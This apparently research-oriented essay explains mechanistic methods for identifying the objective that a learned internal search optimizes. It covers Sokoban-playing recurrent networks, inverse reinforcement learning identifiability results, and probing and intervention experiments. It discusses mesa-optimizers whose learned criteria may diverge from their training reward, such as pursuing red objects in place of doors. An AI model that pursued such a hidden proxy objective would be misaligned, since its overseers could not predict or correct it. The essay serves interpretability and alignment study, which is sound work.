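# Mechanistic methods for identifying the objective an internal search optimizes

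## What an internal search is, and where its criterion could sit

An internal search is a process inside a neural network that forms several candidate plans or outputs, compares them and selects one. The search criterion, which the AI safety literature also calls the mesa-objective, is whatever in the network determines which candidate is selected. In an ordinary search program, an engineer writes the criterion and anyone with the code can read it, as with a chess engine's evaluation function or a route planner's destination. Some networks learn to search without anyone programming them to. Their criterion is somewhere in the trained parameters, unlabelled, and it may not match what training rewarded. Mechanistic methods look for it by measuring and altering what happens inside the network, rather than only observing the network's behaviour.

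### Sokoban and learning from reward

Much of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong move can make the level unsolvable. The usual research version has four boxes, four targets and an 8×8 playable area. Its levels come from Boxoban, a collection of machine-generated puzzles with 900,000 training levels and further sets graded medium and hard.

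Reinforcement learning trains an agent on such a task with a numerical reward. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) gave their agent +1 for putting a box on a target, -1 for taking one off, -0.1 for every step and +10 for solving the level. The median training level takes 30 moves, so an agent that solves it without taking a box off a target scores 4 + 10 - 3 = 11 points. Other teams set the step penalty at -0.01, so the same solution scores 13.7 and extra moves barely lower the total.

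A policy turns what the agent has observed so far into a probability for each action, such as 0.9 for "up" with the rest split among the other directions. The return is the total reward from some moment onwards, usually with later rewards discounted, as in R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where γ is at most 1. A value function estimates the expected return from a given state under the current policy. If the player stands right behind the last box and the box is two pushes from its target, the undiscounted value for a competent player is 1 + 10 - 0.2 = 10.8.

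The Sokoban networks learn by an actor-critic method, in which one network outputs both a policy and a value estimate. After each action a, the training algorithm shifts the weights in the direction (g - v)∇log π(a), where g is the return that followed, v is the value estimate and π(a) is the probability the policy gave to that action. A return above the estimate makes the action more likely, and a return below it makes the action less likely. The reward affects the network through training updates like this one. It doesn't affect the finished network's actions, because that network receives a picture of the board and no score.

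An agent is model-free if its designers gave it neither a model of its environment nor a planner. Researchers studying such an agent first have to establish that it performs a search at all. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, instead learns a model of the game and runs a hand-written tree search over it, so researchers already know where the search is.

### Reading and changing activations

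Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. In a Sokoban network, one activation might rise whenever a box is going to move right from a certain square.

Researchers test for such things with a linear probe, a linear classifier or regressor trained to predict some quantity from the activations. For example, a probe for the direction in which a box will leave a square computes a score wₖ·g for each direction k, where g is the list of activations at that square and wₖ is a list of learned weights. It predicts the direction with the highest score. Since the probe might compute the answer itself, researchers also train a baseline probe on the raw observation. If the baseline does equally well, the experiment hasn't shown that the network adds anything.

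An intervention is a deliberate change to activations or weights. An experimenter who has found the weights wₖ for "right" can add them to the activations at a square and see whether the agent now pushes the box right. Without this step, a good probe proves little, because the network may contain information that it never uses. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) gives an example from chess. A probe that seems to read "king safety" may really be reading the number of pieces on the board, which correlates with king safety. Interventions also have a weakness, because it is hard to make a network represent the king as safe without changing other things connected with the king's safety.

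### What makes a system an optimizer

The standard definition of an optimizer comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but runs no search, so it is not an optimizer, although the person who designed it was. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer.

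Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so no amount of good performance can show that it is one. The definition also requires the system to represent its objective explicitly, but a network might compare plans by a rule that is only implicit in its computation. The term "search criterion" covers both explicit objectives and implicit rules.

Having a plan is a weaker property than searching. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and a search as a process that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. A network could hold a single plan and revise it as it acts, without generating alternatives. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use an intermediate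 test, under which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. An agent could pass that test while holding only one plan at a time.

The candidates also don't have to be whole plans. A chess player often looks first for threats that any acceptable move must deal with. NicholasKees and janus point out that a network might likewise search over constraints or subproblems, in which case looking only for complete candidate solutions would miss the search.

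### Reward, value, criterion and apparent goal

An example from Hubinger and colleagues helps distinguish four things that are easy to confuse. An agent learns to solve mazes in which every door happens to be red, and it receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise.

The training reward is the rule "1 for a door". It belongs to the training set-up and shapes the weights.

The value estimate is the network's forecast of future reward, and this forecast should rise as the agent nears a door. Training pushes the forecast towards accuracy. But forecasting reward doesn't amount to preferring it, and the network may compute the forecast in a branch that doesn't affect which way the agent turns.

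If the agent compares routes at all, the search criterion is what it uses to choose one. That criterion could be "ends at a door" or "ends at something red", since both pick the same route in every training maze.

An observer ascribes a goal to an agent by watching its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues call this goal the behavioural objective and define it as the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would infer from that behaviour. Anything that behaves has one, though it may be trivial. A bottle cap, for example, perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. In red-door mazes, the observer cannot tell the two candidate goals apart. A maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors would distinguish them, but the observer would have to think of building it.

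The training reward shapes an agent's weights, the weights determine its search criterion, and the criterion drives its behaviour. Someone observing the behaviour therefore sees the criterion only indirectly, and the reward more indirectly still. An agent that only follows learned reflexes has no search criterion, though it still has a training reward and an apparent goal, and may well produce value estimates. A method that always returns a search criterion will give a false result for such an agent.

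### Places where a criterion could sit

Any search algorithm needs a representation of states, a model of which state follows from which action, a heuristic for choosing what to explore next, and a value function for choosing the final plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), the source of this list, adds that the order of exploration also affects how the options compare. A preference can therefore enter in the final choice or earlier, in what the search explores. In a learned network, the preference could take at least five forms.

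In the simplest case, the criterion is a stored target. A*, a textbook route-finding algorithm, takes a coordinate as its destination and measures candidate routes against it. A network might similarly hold an activation pattern that represents the destination, with separate machinery that finds the way. Researchers could then locate the pattern with a probe, overwrite it and see whether the agent heads competently for the new destination. NicholasKees and janus expect a general-purpose search to have this layout because it must accept many different targets. They think the layout would also be useful in a network with only one final target, if the network breaks the problem into subproblems with their own targets. This is an argument about what training should favour, so whether a particular network has this layout still needs to be checked.

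The criterion could also be a score attached to each plan, as in the tree searches that game-playing programs run. To find it, the experimenter must identify the plans the network considers, including those it rejects, and find a quantity that is higher for the chosen plan than for the others. A probe for the value of the current state is not enough, because it gives only one number per board. If the quantity is the score the search uses, raising it for a rejected plan should make the network choose that plan.

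The criterion could also lie in the dynamics of the search. Suppose two partial plans grow outwards square by square, and the first to connect a box with a target suppresses the other. Short routes will usually win, even though no activation represents length. A probe for plan length would find nothing, which would wrongly suggest that the network is indifferent to length. Finding such a criterion requires reading the weights that make plans grow and compete, or giving the longer plan a head start and seeing whether it wins. Taufeeque and colleagues report this kind of competition between plans in a Sokoban network.

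A network may instead hold a pointer to something in its environment. Its activations then contain a location that changes from level to level, while the criterion for choosing that location is in the weights. In a maze with a red door, decoding the pointer gives the door's position, but not whether the network selected it for being a door or for being red. Researchers can find out by recolouring and moving objects one at a time and recording which changes move the pointer.

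Finally, there may be no single criterion. The network may use many rules that apply in different contexts, such as "push towards the nearest target, except along a wall or when another box is in the way". An edit that redirects the agent on one board would then do nothing on the next, and researchers could only list the rules and the conditions under which each applies. This case is the hardest to establish because it looks much like a failure to find a criterion that exists. It can also occur in combination with the others. In the network where Taufeeque and colleagues found the race between plans, moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle sometimes changes which plan wins, for no reason they could identify.

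So a negative result from any one method is weak evidence by itself. For example, an experiment that looks for a linearly encoded score will not find one in a network that favors some plans over others by different means.

### The DRC network and the signs that it plans

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. It is recurrent, so it carries activations over from one moment to the next, and convolutional, so it applies the same small set of weights at every square of the board. Each layer keeps a grid of activations in the shape of the board, with 32 numbers per square. At each update, the layer combines each square's numbers mostly with those of its immediate neighbours, but a pooled summary of the whole board also lets distant squares affect one another.

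The most studied version, DRC(3,3), has three such layers and runs through all of them three times, called ticks, before every move. This gives the network nine sequential layers of computation per move, in addition to whatever it has kept from earlier moves. A final, ordinary block converts the result into action probabilities and a value estimate. The network has about 1.29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and no part of it was designed as a model of Sokoban or as a search.

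The research organisation FAR.AI trained one copy for 2 billion steps with the -0.1 step penalty, and both papers by Taufeeque and colleagues study that copy. Bush and colleagues separately trained another copy for 250 million steps with a penalty of -0.01. The two share a design but not their weights or exact reward, so a finding about one is good evidence, but not proof, that the same is true of the other.

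Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour and looked for three signs of it. The first was coping with unfamiliar situations. Their DRC solved 99% of the test levels after a billion steps of training, while the next best design, a large feedforward network, failed four times as often. The DRC's performance dropped by only 3.5% when the board had seven boxes instead of four. The second sign was learning from limited data. With only 10,000 training levels, the gap between training and test performance was 6.5% for DRC(3,3) and 33.5% for a smaller version with one layer and one tick.

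The third and most telling mark of a planner is that it does better with more time to think, which a set of fixed reflexes should not. The team held the agent still at the start of a level so that the network kept computing on an unchanged board. DRC networks then solved about 5% more of the medium levels, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve. On FAR.AI's copy, Taufeeque and colleagues measured a gain of 4.7% from six such thinking steps, with a slight decline beyond sixteen. In the levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it had otherwise been pushing its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

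The same agent also gives itself extra computing time. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, mostly within the first five steps of a level, even though every step carries a penalty of 0.1. Six forced thinking steps removed about three quarters of these early circles. The team then retrained the network with an added "do nothing" action that had a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more the agent stood still, while the total number of steps spent circling or waiting stayed roughly constant. This would be expected if the agent circles to gain computing time.

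These results show that the network uses extra computation, but not that the computation compares plans. The 2024 paper concluded, with low confidence, that DRC(3,3) does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. Probes for such a value had found none. A year later, a team that included some of the same researchers examined the network's weights, found competing plans and a mechanism that chooses between them, and called the network a mesa-optimizer. Whether it meets the 2019 definition depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represented", because its preference for short routes is not stored anywhere as a number.

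## Why behaviour leaves the objective undetermined, and what access to activations adds

Suppose a Sokoban level has one box left to place, and the player can get it onto its target in either 7 steps or 13. In Taufeeque and colleagues' reward scheme, placing the last box adds 11 points and each step subtracts 0.1. The return is 11 - 0.7 = 10.3 for the short route and 11 - 1.3 = 9.7 for the long one, so an agent that maximizes return takes the short route. With Bush and colleagues' smaller penalty of 0.01 per step, the returns are 10.93 and 10.87, and the agent still takes the short route.

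An agent with a different objective would also take the short route. It might have no step penalty and receive a reward of 1 at the target, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. The short route is then worth 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 and the long one 0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25. A third agent might not calculate totals at all, but develop several partial plans in parallel and follow the first one that forms a complete route.

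An observer could not tell these three agents apart on this level, however many times they played it, but other levels might separate them. Suppose an agent can reach only one of two targets, one worth 1 point and 5 steps away, the other worth 2 points and 13 steps away. The agent with a step penalty values the near target at 0.5 and the far one at 0.7, so it goes to the far one. The agent that discounts values them at 0.59 and 0.51, so it goes to the near one. To identify the agent that races its plans, an observer needs a level with a short route that connects late. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, the weights that extend a plan straight ahead are larger than those that turn it, so a short route with many corners might lose to a longer, straighter one. But an observer would have to suspect a race before thinking of building such a level. An experiment on that network's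 activations, described later, settles the two-route case for that network.

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is the problem of inverse reinforcement learning. In its basic form, the observer knows how the environment works, sees the agent's whole policy and assumes that the policy is optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions are compatible with such a policy. When the reward depends only on the state, the condition for every action a is

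(P_π - P_a)(I - γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_π holds the probabilities of moving between states under the agent's policy, and P_a holds those probabilities under action a. The product (I - γP_π)⁻¹R lists the value of each state. So the condition requires that, in every state, no other action would give the next state a higher expected value.

Many reward functions meet this condition. R = 0 always does, because every policy is optimal when the reward is always zero. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This selects a single reward, but the agent's behaviour gives no reason to think that its actual reward has the widest margin.

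Some of the freedom has a regular form. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that one can take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and replace the reward r with

r' = r + γΦ(s') - Φ(s)

where s is the current state and s' the next, without changing which policies are optimal. To see why, add up the extra terms along a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with discounting:

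[γΦ(s₁) - Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) - Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) - Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of s₁ appears twice, as +γΦ(s₁) and -γΦ(s₁), so it cancels. So does the potential of every later state, and only -Φ(s₀) remains. This change, known as potential shaping, therefore adds the same constant to the return of every policy from a given starting state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) clarifies that an agent can't raise its total by repeating a loop, even though individual steps around the loop can each earn a positive bonus. In a task that ends, setting the potential to zero at every end state keeps the added constant the same for every policy.

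In the two-route level, suppose there is no discounting and let Φ be -0.1 times the minimum number of steps the player still needs to finish. A step that brings the solution one step closer now has a net reward of 0, and a step that takes the player one step further away has a net reward of -0.2. The short route returns 11 and the long one 10.4. Both totals have risen by 0.7, so the gap is still 0.6. No observation of an optimal agent could show whether its objective penalizes every step or only detours.

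Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: any change to the reward other than potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number can make an optimal policy suboptimal in some environment. In a single given environment, though, many more changes leave the optimal policies the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which ones. Even knowing every optimal action in every state places no restriction on the value function. An observer can choose any function Ψ of the state as the value function and find a reward to match it. The reward only has to make the expected value of the reward plus γΨ(s') equal to Ψ(s) for the optimal actions and less than Ψ(s) for all the others.

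An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its objective, provided that it makes large mistakes less often than small ones. Researchers often model such an agent as Boltzmann-rational, which means it takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βA). A is the action's advantage, which is its expected return minus that of the best action, and β sets how reliably the agent avoids losses. Suppose the agent chooses between the two routes once, and β is 1. The agent penalised for each step takes the short route 65% of the time, and the one that discounts takes it 56% of the time. An observer who doesn't know β can't tell the two apart from this choice alone, because a discounting agent with a β of 2.7 would also take the short route 65% of the time. Observing a second choice, between routes of 3 and 9 steps, would help. The step penalties still differ by 0.6, but the difference between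 the discounted rewards rises from 0.22 to 0.34, so only the discounting agent would take the short route more often.

Skalse and colleagues proved that an observer who has unlimited data of this kind and knows β can determine the reward up to potential shaping and changes that leave every action's expected reward the same. An example of the second kind is raising the reward for one possible outcome of an action and lowering it for another to compensate.

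### Which ambiguities matter

Some of these ambiguities never affect what the agent does, such as whether every reward is doubled. Amin and Singh (2016) proved in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, when rewards are attached to states, adding the same constant to every reward also leaves an optimal agent's behaviour unchanged in every environment. They compare such differences to counting money in dollars or in cents.

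That result holds for tasks that go on forever, but Sokoban levels end. Adding 0.2 to the reward for every step turns the penalty of 0.1 into a bonus of 0.1. The short route then returns 11.7 and the long one 12.3, and an optimal agent would put off finishing for as long as it could. So even an apparently trivial difference between two reward functions can change the optimal behaviour, depending on the task.

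Other ambiguities are harmless only while the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if an agent really is Boltzmann-rational, a reward inferred from enough of its behaviour ranks all policies in that environment as the true reward does. If the agent is optimal, the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true reward but may rank the others wrongly.

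Neither guarantee carries over to a new environment. Skalse and Abate measure the disagreement between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1. They prove that if the transition probabilities change even slightly, for even one state and action, two reward functions that fit the old behaviour can disagree by the full 1 in the new environment. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. Raising the reward for reaching the first by 1,000 and lowering the reward for reaching the second by 1,000 leaves the average unchanged, so the agent behaves as before. If the odds then shift to 51:49 in favour of the first, the action earns 20 points more on average, and replacing 1,000 with a larger number can make this difference arbitrarily large.

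Changing the discount factor has a similar effect. If someone shapes a reward with a discount of γ₁ and the agent plans with γ₂, the potentials no longer cancel. Each step carries an extra reward of (γ₁ - γ₂)Φ(s'), where Φ can be arbitrarily large.

Moves in Sokoban are deterministic, so there are no odds to shift. But the rules forbid some moves, and behaviour doesn't show how much an agent would value them. Because no player can pull a box, rewards of +100 and -100 for pulling one fit every player's behaviour equally well. In a version of the game that allowed pulling, the two rewards would lead to very different play. The red-door mazes have the same problem, because none of them contains a blue door.

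These worst-case theorems show that bizarre rewards are compatible with the behaviour, but not whether training would ever produce a network that pursued one. The result about changed transition probabilities also depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. Even so, the theorems mean that we can't infer a network's objective from its behaviour in training levels and assume that the answer will be roughly right in roughly similar levels.

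### Choosing the environments

An observer who can build new environments can learn more about what an agent values. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square x in a maze. The agent may value only x, or it may also value, somewhat less, a square y that lies on the way. Moving the walls can show which is true. In one rearranged maze, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows that it values y and gives an idea of how much.

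They then asked how much the observer could learn about the reward if free to choose any transition probabilities. Their procedure first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose which state in each pair to stay in. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same method finds the worst state. For every other state, the observer then lets the agent either stay there or take a gamble between the best state and the worst. If the agent gambles, the observer worsens the odds, and if it stays, the observer improves them. The odds at which the agent is indifferent give the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. For d states and an error of at most ε, the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε). With 64 states and an error of 0.01, it takes 6 experiments to find the best state, 6 to find the worst, and 7 more to estimate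 the rewards of all the others.

An experimenter could not do all this in a real maze, so Amin and Singh also tested a version in which the observer could only put up walls. On a 10×10 grid, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They first tried to infer the rewards from one maze at a time, using 100 different mazes and several settings of the usual method. Even the best of these attempts misjudged some square by more than 5 points on average, half the largest reward. They also proved that a greedy rule for choosing a series of mazes, which always picks the maze that is expected to rule out the most reward functions, needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy.

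The procedure assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment it meets, including ones unlike anything it has seen, and that its reward for each state stays the same. A trained network is unlikely to meet these conditions. If a Sokoban network pushes a box into a corner on a strange level, it may have failed to solve the level, but an observer who assumes optimality must conclude that putting the box there served its objective. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for language model agents.

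For example, Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, navigate small grid worlds to a goal square. In some grids, the model needed a key to open a door, and it fetched the key every time. When they removed the door but left the now-useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were steps towards the key. In other grids, two equally short paths led to the goal and one of them passed the key. The model collected the key in 67% of those runs. Its objective may place some value on keys, or the objective may be only to reach the goal square and the model may plan badly when a key is present, perhaps because keys are usually useful. Arghal and colleagues describe the key as a distractor, which is the second reading, but the moves alone are consistent with both.

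### Planner and reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) turns this problem into a general argument. The paper is about human preferences, but its argument applies to any agent whose competence is uncertain. It treats the agent's policy π as the output of a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer knows π and wants to recover both the planner and the reward function.

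Without further assumptions this is hopeless. Any reward function fits any policy, because one can always pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π. The natural response is to prefer simple explanations, and most of the paper is about why that fails. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. They point to three absurd pairs that reproduce any policy:

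- a planner that outputs π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that maximizes the reward for its very next action, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that minimizes the reward for its very next action, with a reward of -1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else

A program for any of these absurd pairs is barely longer than a program for π. A program for the correct pair can't be much shorter than one for π, because running the planner on the reward produces π. So the absurd pairs are always close to the simplest available.

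Behaviour also fits a second pair, in which the correct reward has its sign reversed and the planner minimizes reward instead of maximizing it. This pair is about as simple as the correct one and predicts the same actions in every environment. For example, an expert Sokoban player's moves are consistent with a reward that penalizes solved levels and a planner that minimizes that reward. Building more levels would not resolve this ambiguity, so it is worse than the kind that Amin and Singh showed how to remove.

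The argument depends partly on the programming language, because program length varies between languages and the proofs need one in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, but they base this on how intricate human biases are. A small network trained on one game might have a fairly simple planner and a very simple reward. The true pair would then be about as simple as the absurd ones, and simplicity still wouldn't identify it.

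They conclude that the observer has to bring in assumptions about what counts as sensible planning, because no amount of observation can supply them. Skalse and Abate analysed how wrong assumptions affect the inferred reward. An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rationality can be mistaken about β and still infer a reward that ranks the policies correctly, but any other mistake can make the ranking wrong. If the observer assumes perfect optimality, any mistake at all can do so.

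### What the selection mechanism adds

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument uses only the policy as data. For a neural network, researchers also have the weights and activations, which show how the network arrives at its actions. Two pairs of planner and reward function that predict the same actions can still predict different weights and activations.

Evidence about the mechanism can supply some of what an observer of behaviour has to assume. A planner that outputs the same policy π for every reward is a collection of reflexes, and a planner that considers only its next action has no use for a representation of later ones. Taufeeque and colleagues found plans in the DRC that neither planner would contain. These plans extend about 50 steps ahead, and changing them changed the agent's moves.

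Access to activations doesn't rule out the sign-reversed pair, but the pair no longer causes a problem for prediction. Suppose researchers find a number attached to each candidate plan and a circuit that selects the plan with the highest number. The same circuit could be described as selecting the plan with the lowest value of minus that number, and both descriptions give the same predictions in every level. Trouble arises only if someone combines the reward from one description with the planner from the other. Armstrong and Mindermann worried about this because they were considering a machine that infers a person's reward function and then tries to maximize it. A finding about a network's search criterion should therefore include whether the network selects for high or low values.

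An experimenter can also tell the agents in the two-route level apart by their mechanisms. If a network stores a total for each route, adding 0.7 to the long route's total raises it to 10.4, which exceeds the short route's 10.3. If the network stores discounted rewards, adding 0.23 is enough. A network that races its plans has no such number to change, so the experimenter would have to give the longer plan a head start.

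It is also unclear where to draw the line between planner and reward. The racing network can be described as having a reward that favours short routes, or as having a reward for getting the box onto the target and a planner that tends to find short routes first. Both descriptions fit the same circuit, and inspecting it more closely won't show which is right. The difference matters little if the circuit is understood well enough to predict the network's choices in new levels. It could matter for guessing how further training would change the network, because training that improved the planner might remove a bias towards short routes that came from the planner but leave one that came from the reward.

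Activations can also help distinguish a strange objective from a mistaken belief. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to decode where the language model located itself and the goal. A move that is wrong on the actual grid can be right on the decoded one, in which case an odd preference isn't needed to explain it. They found that the model's maps were coarse and that its moves were broadly consistent with them.

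### Recovering a reward from a value estimate

Value estimates seem to offer a more direct route. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state, and write V(s) for the value of state s under the agent's policy. The first term of the discounted sum is the reward in s itself, and everything after it equals, on average, γ times the value of the next state, so

V(s) = r(s) + γE[V(s')]

where E is the average over the next states that the agent's policy leads to. This is the Bellman equation. Moving one term to the other side gives

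r(s) = V(s) - γE[V(s')]

Skalse and colleagues confirm that if the policy is known and the reward depends only on the state, the value function determines the reward uniquely. Behaviour alone can never do this. In the two-route level, an agent whose reward penalises every step has a value of 10.3 at the start of the short route and 10.9 one step before the end. An agent whose reward penalises only detours has a value of 11 all the way. The two agents always act alike, but reading their values would distinguish them.

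Researchers who decode something that looks like a value from a network's activations could therefore calculate the reward that goes with it, but the same calculation gives a reward for any bounded function of the state that a probe can read. For any such function f(s), setting r(s) = f(s) - γE[f(s')] makes f satisfy the Bellman equation for r. When γ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so f is exactly the value function for r.

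For example, let f be the number of boxes on targets, which any Sokoban network probably represents, and let γ be 0.9. When two boxes are on targets and the next move won't change that, the formula gives a reward of 2 - 1.8 = 0.2. In the state just before the player places a third box, it gives 2 - 2.7 = -0.7. We learn nothing about the agent's objective from these rewards, because the formula is meant for values and f is a count of boxes. Taken at face value, they would mean that the agent dislikes states in which it is about to make progress.

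Real value estimates also make the reward hard to recover accurately, because it is a small difference between large numbers. Along the short route, without discounting, the first step gives a reward of 10.3 - 10.4 = -0.1. If each probe reading is off by up to 0.1, or about 1%, the result could lie anywhere between -0.3 and +0.1, so the agent might appear to be rewarded for walking.

Researchers could partly check whether a quantity is the value function by comparing the rewards they recover from it at several stages of training, and discard it if the rewards differ each time. The reward for a state should stay the same when the agent's policy changes, because the value function changes with the policy and compensates. The number of boxes in a given position doesn't depend on what the agent will do next, so the reward calculated from it changes whenever the policy does.

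A quantity that passed this check would probably be a value estimate. But actor-critic training fits that estimate to the training reward, so the recovered reward would most likely be the training reward, which the researchers already knew. The recovered reward would be the search criterion only if the network used the estimate to choose between plans, and establishing that requires an intervention.

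## Reading plans with linear probes

Researchers have to find a network's plans before they can study why it selects one over another. A network that plays Sokoban could represent a plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up", or as a set of routes on the board. Bush and colleagues looked for both in their copy of DRC(3,3) by training linear probes to predict what the agent would do later in the level.

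Each probe for lists of moves used all of a layer's activations to predict the agent's action a fixed number of steps later, from one to ten. These probes did only a little better than baseline probes trained on the observation. Probes for routes did far better, with far fewer weights.

### Two labels for every square

Bush and colleagues defined two labels for each square of the board. One is the direction the agent will be moving when it next enters the square. The other is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each label can be up, down, left, right or never.

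Suppose the agent is about to push a box two squares to the right, onto a target. The box's square and the one next to it have the box label "right", and the target has the label "never". After the first push, the starting square's label changes to "never", unless the agent will later push another box through it. The labels, drawn as arrows, trace the routes that the agent and the boxes will follow.

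The smallest probe predicts a square's label from a layer's 32 activations at that square. There are five possible labels, so the probe has 32 × 5 = 160 weights. A larger probe also receives the activations at the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 weights. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes, or about 107,000 board positions, and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels.

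On most boards, the agent will never enter many of the squares again, so a probe that always answered "never" would often be right. The team therefore scored the probes by macro F1. The F1 score for one label is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct and R is the share of true cases that it finds. Macro F1 is the average over the five labels, so "up" counts as much as "never". Averaging the published scores for each label gives these results for the network's second layer:

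| Label | Squares given to the probe | Probe on activations | Baseline probe on observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's direction | 1 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's direction | 9 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Box's direction | 1 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box's direction | 9 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The surrounding squares help the baseline a lot, because they show where the nearby walls and boxes are. They hardly help the probe on activations, so the network seems to store its forecast for each square at that square.

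### Could the probe be doing the work?

The trained agent always takes the action it rates highest, and Sokoban has no randomness, so the board at the start of a level determines everything the agent will do. A baseline probe on the observation therefore measures only how much information about later moves a linear formula can extract. A stronger baseline, such as a separate network trained on the whole board, might predict the labels well, but it would have to work out the routes, which is what the comparison suggests the DRC does.

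However, in an agent trained on Craftax, a survival game, probes for the agent's goal did not beat the baseline, as described later.

A probe with enough capacity might compute the answer itself from activations that only describe the board. The one-square probe can't do this, because its only information about the rest of the board is what the network has already moved to that square. More powerful probes need a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels, such as a random partner for each square of a chessboard. If the probe learns the arbitrary labels as accurately as the real ones, its accuracy reflects its own capacity more than what the network has computed.

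Another check is to train the probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, did this with Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. They studied only the network, which takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability in a single pass. Each of their 22,500 puzzles had one winning first move, which Leela found and a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight, a pawn takes it, and a rook delivers checkmate.

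The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. The probe predicted the third move's landing square by comparing the activations at the first move's landing square with those at every other square. It was right 92% of the time on Leela and 15% on the copy with random weights. This is good evidence that Leela's training produced the information, although the 15% baseline is easy to beat because a random network also scrambles information about the board.

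The concern is more serious for the grid-navigating language model that Arghal and colleagues studied. They decoded its next ten moves with a transformer, which might be able to do some of the navigating itself. To limit this, they had the decoder output all ten moves at once, so that it could not derive later moves from earlier ones. They also compared decoders of one, two and four layers, reasoning that larger decoders should do better if they were solving the maze themselves. The two-layer decoder did best overall, but the four-layer decoder may have overfitted, since it had only 3,000 training trajectories.

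The two-layer decoder predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations recorded before the model wrote out its reasoning, and 66.5% of the time from activations recorded afterwards. For longer plans, the earlier activations gave better predictions. The decoder's best result for five-move plans came from these activations, with all of the first five moves correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. But a decoder that had learned only that moves tend to repeat, as they do in an open grid, would also beat random guessing, so the five-move results are weak evidence of a plan.

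Arghal and colleagues decoded the model's map of the grid. In 11×11 grids, a small nonlinear probe identified 75.7% of the squares, but a linear probe identified only 39.1%, so a study using only linear probes would have missed most of the map. Even in 15×15 grids, the decoded goal was on average less than two squares from the real one. The map's accuracy fell from 75% before the model's reasoning to 60% afterward, possibly because the map is less useful once the model has chosen a move.

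### Whose plan is it?

The labels in the Sokoban experiment come from the agent's later behaviour, which is nearly always a correct solution because the agent solves 97.3% of ordinary levels. A probe trained on these labels might therefore be detecting a solution that the network has computed, whether or not the agent will follow it.

Levels that the agent gets wrong can show whether a probe reads the agent's plan or the correct solution. Bush and colleagues built levels in which a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent does this when the corridor is long. In the paper's examples, the decoded plan contains the mistake before the agent makes it, so the probe reads the agent's plan.

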